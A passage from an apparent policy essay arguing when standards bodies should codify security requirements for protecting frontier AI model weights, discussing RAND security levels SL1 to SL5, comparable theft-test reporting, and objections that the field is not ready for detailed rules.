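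Another reason to start is to get comparable evidence. RAND wanted policymakers and companies to have a shared understanding of how security measures translate into actual security. If every developer reported the length of its theft test, the access it gave the testers and the result, an authority could compare their reports even before anyone agreed on a pass mark. Comparable results can still all be wrong in the same way, particularly if developers use the same weak test, but publishing the method at least lets outsiders find the weakness.

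Courts and buyers can also refer to a standard. Miesner and Mattiuzzo warn that judges may expect companies to know even non-binding guidance, which suggests that a standard could matter well before any law cites it. But after a theft, a developer that had followed a weak standard could use its certificate to argue that it had been careful enough.

Opponents of detailed rules say the field isn't ready for them. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, objected to provisions that were inflexible or inconsistent with "ecosystem readiness". It argued that they would use up limited risk management resources without clear added value. The experts behind the second draft of the EU code shared part of this concern and declined to require a fixed set of safety measures because such measures could become outdated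 or even "actively counterproductive". RAND has remained cautious too, and calls its 2026 framework for algorithmic insights "descriptive rather than prescriptive".

This objection is strong for capability thresholds and defences against states, but weak for basic protection of weights. RAND's experts already agreed on most of what SL1 and SL2 require, and their disputes about SL3 concerned details. A standards body could turn those measures into requirements now and leave the rest to an interim code. Slow revision is a serious problem for a list of current attack techniques, but a much smaller one for a duty to track every copy of the weights.

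Waiting also has a downside at the top levels, where the science is least settled. Thiergart and colleagues want frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Secure buildings and chips take years to plan, so their first draft concentrates on requirements that developers cannot add at short notice. Some of this early investment may prove unnecessary, and the draft lists open questions that could change its requirements, including whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. The long lead times are a good reason to publish drafts and order slow-to-deliver equipment early, but not yet to make all of SL5 a condition of conformity.
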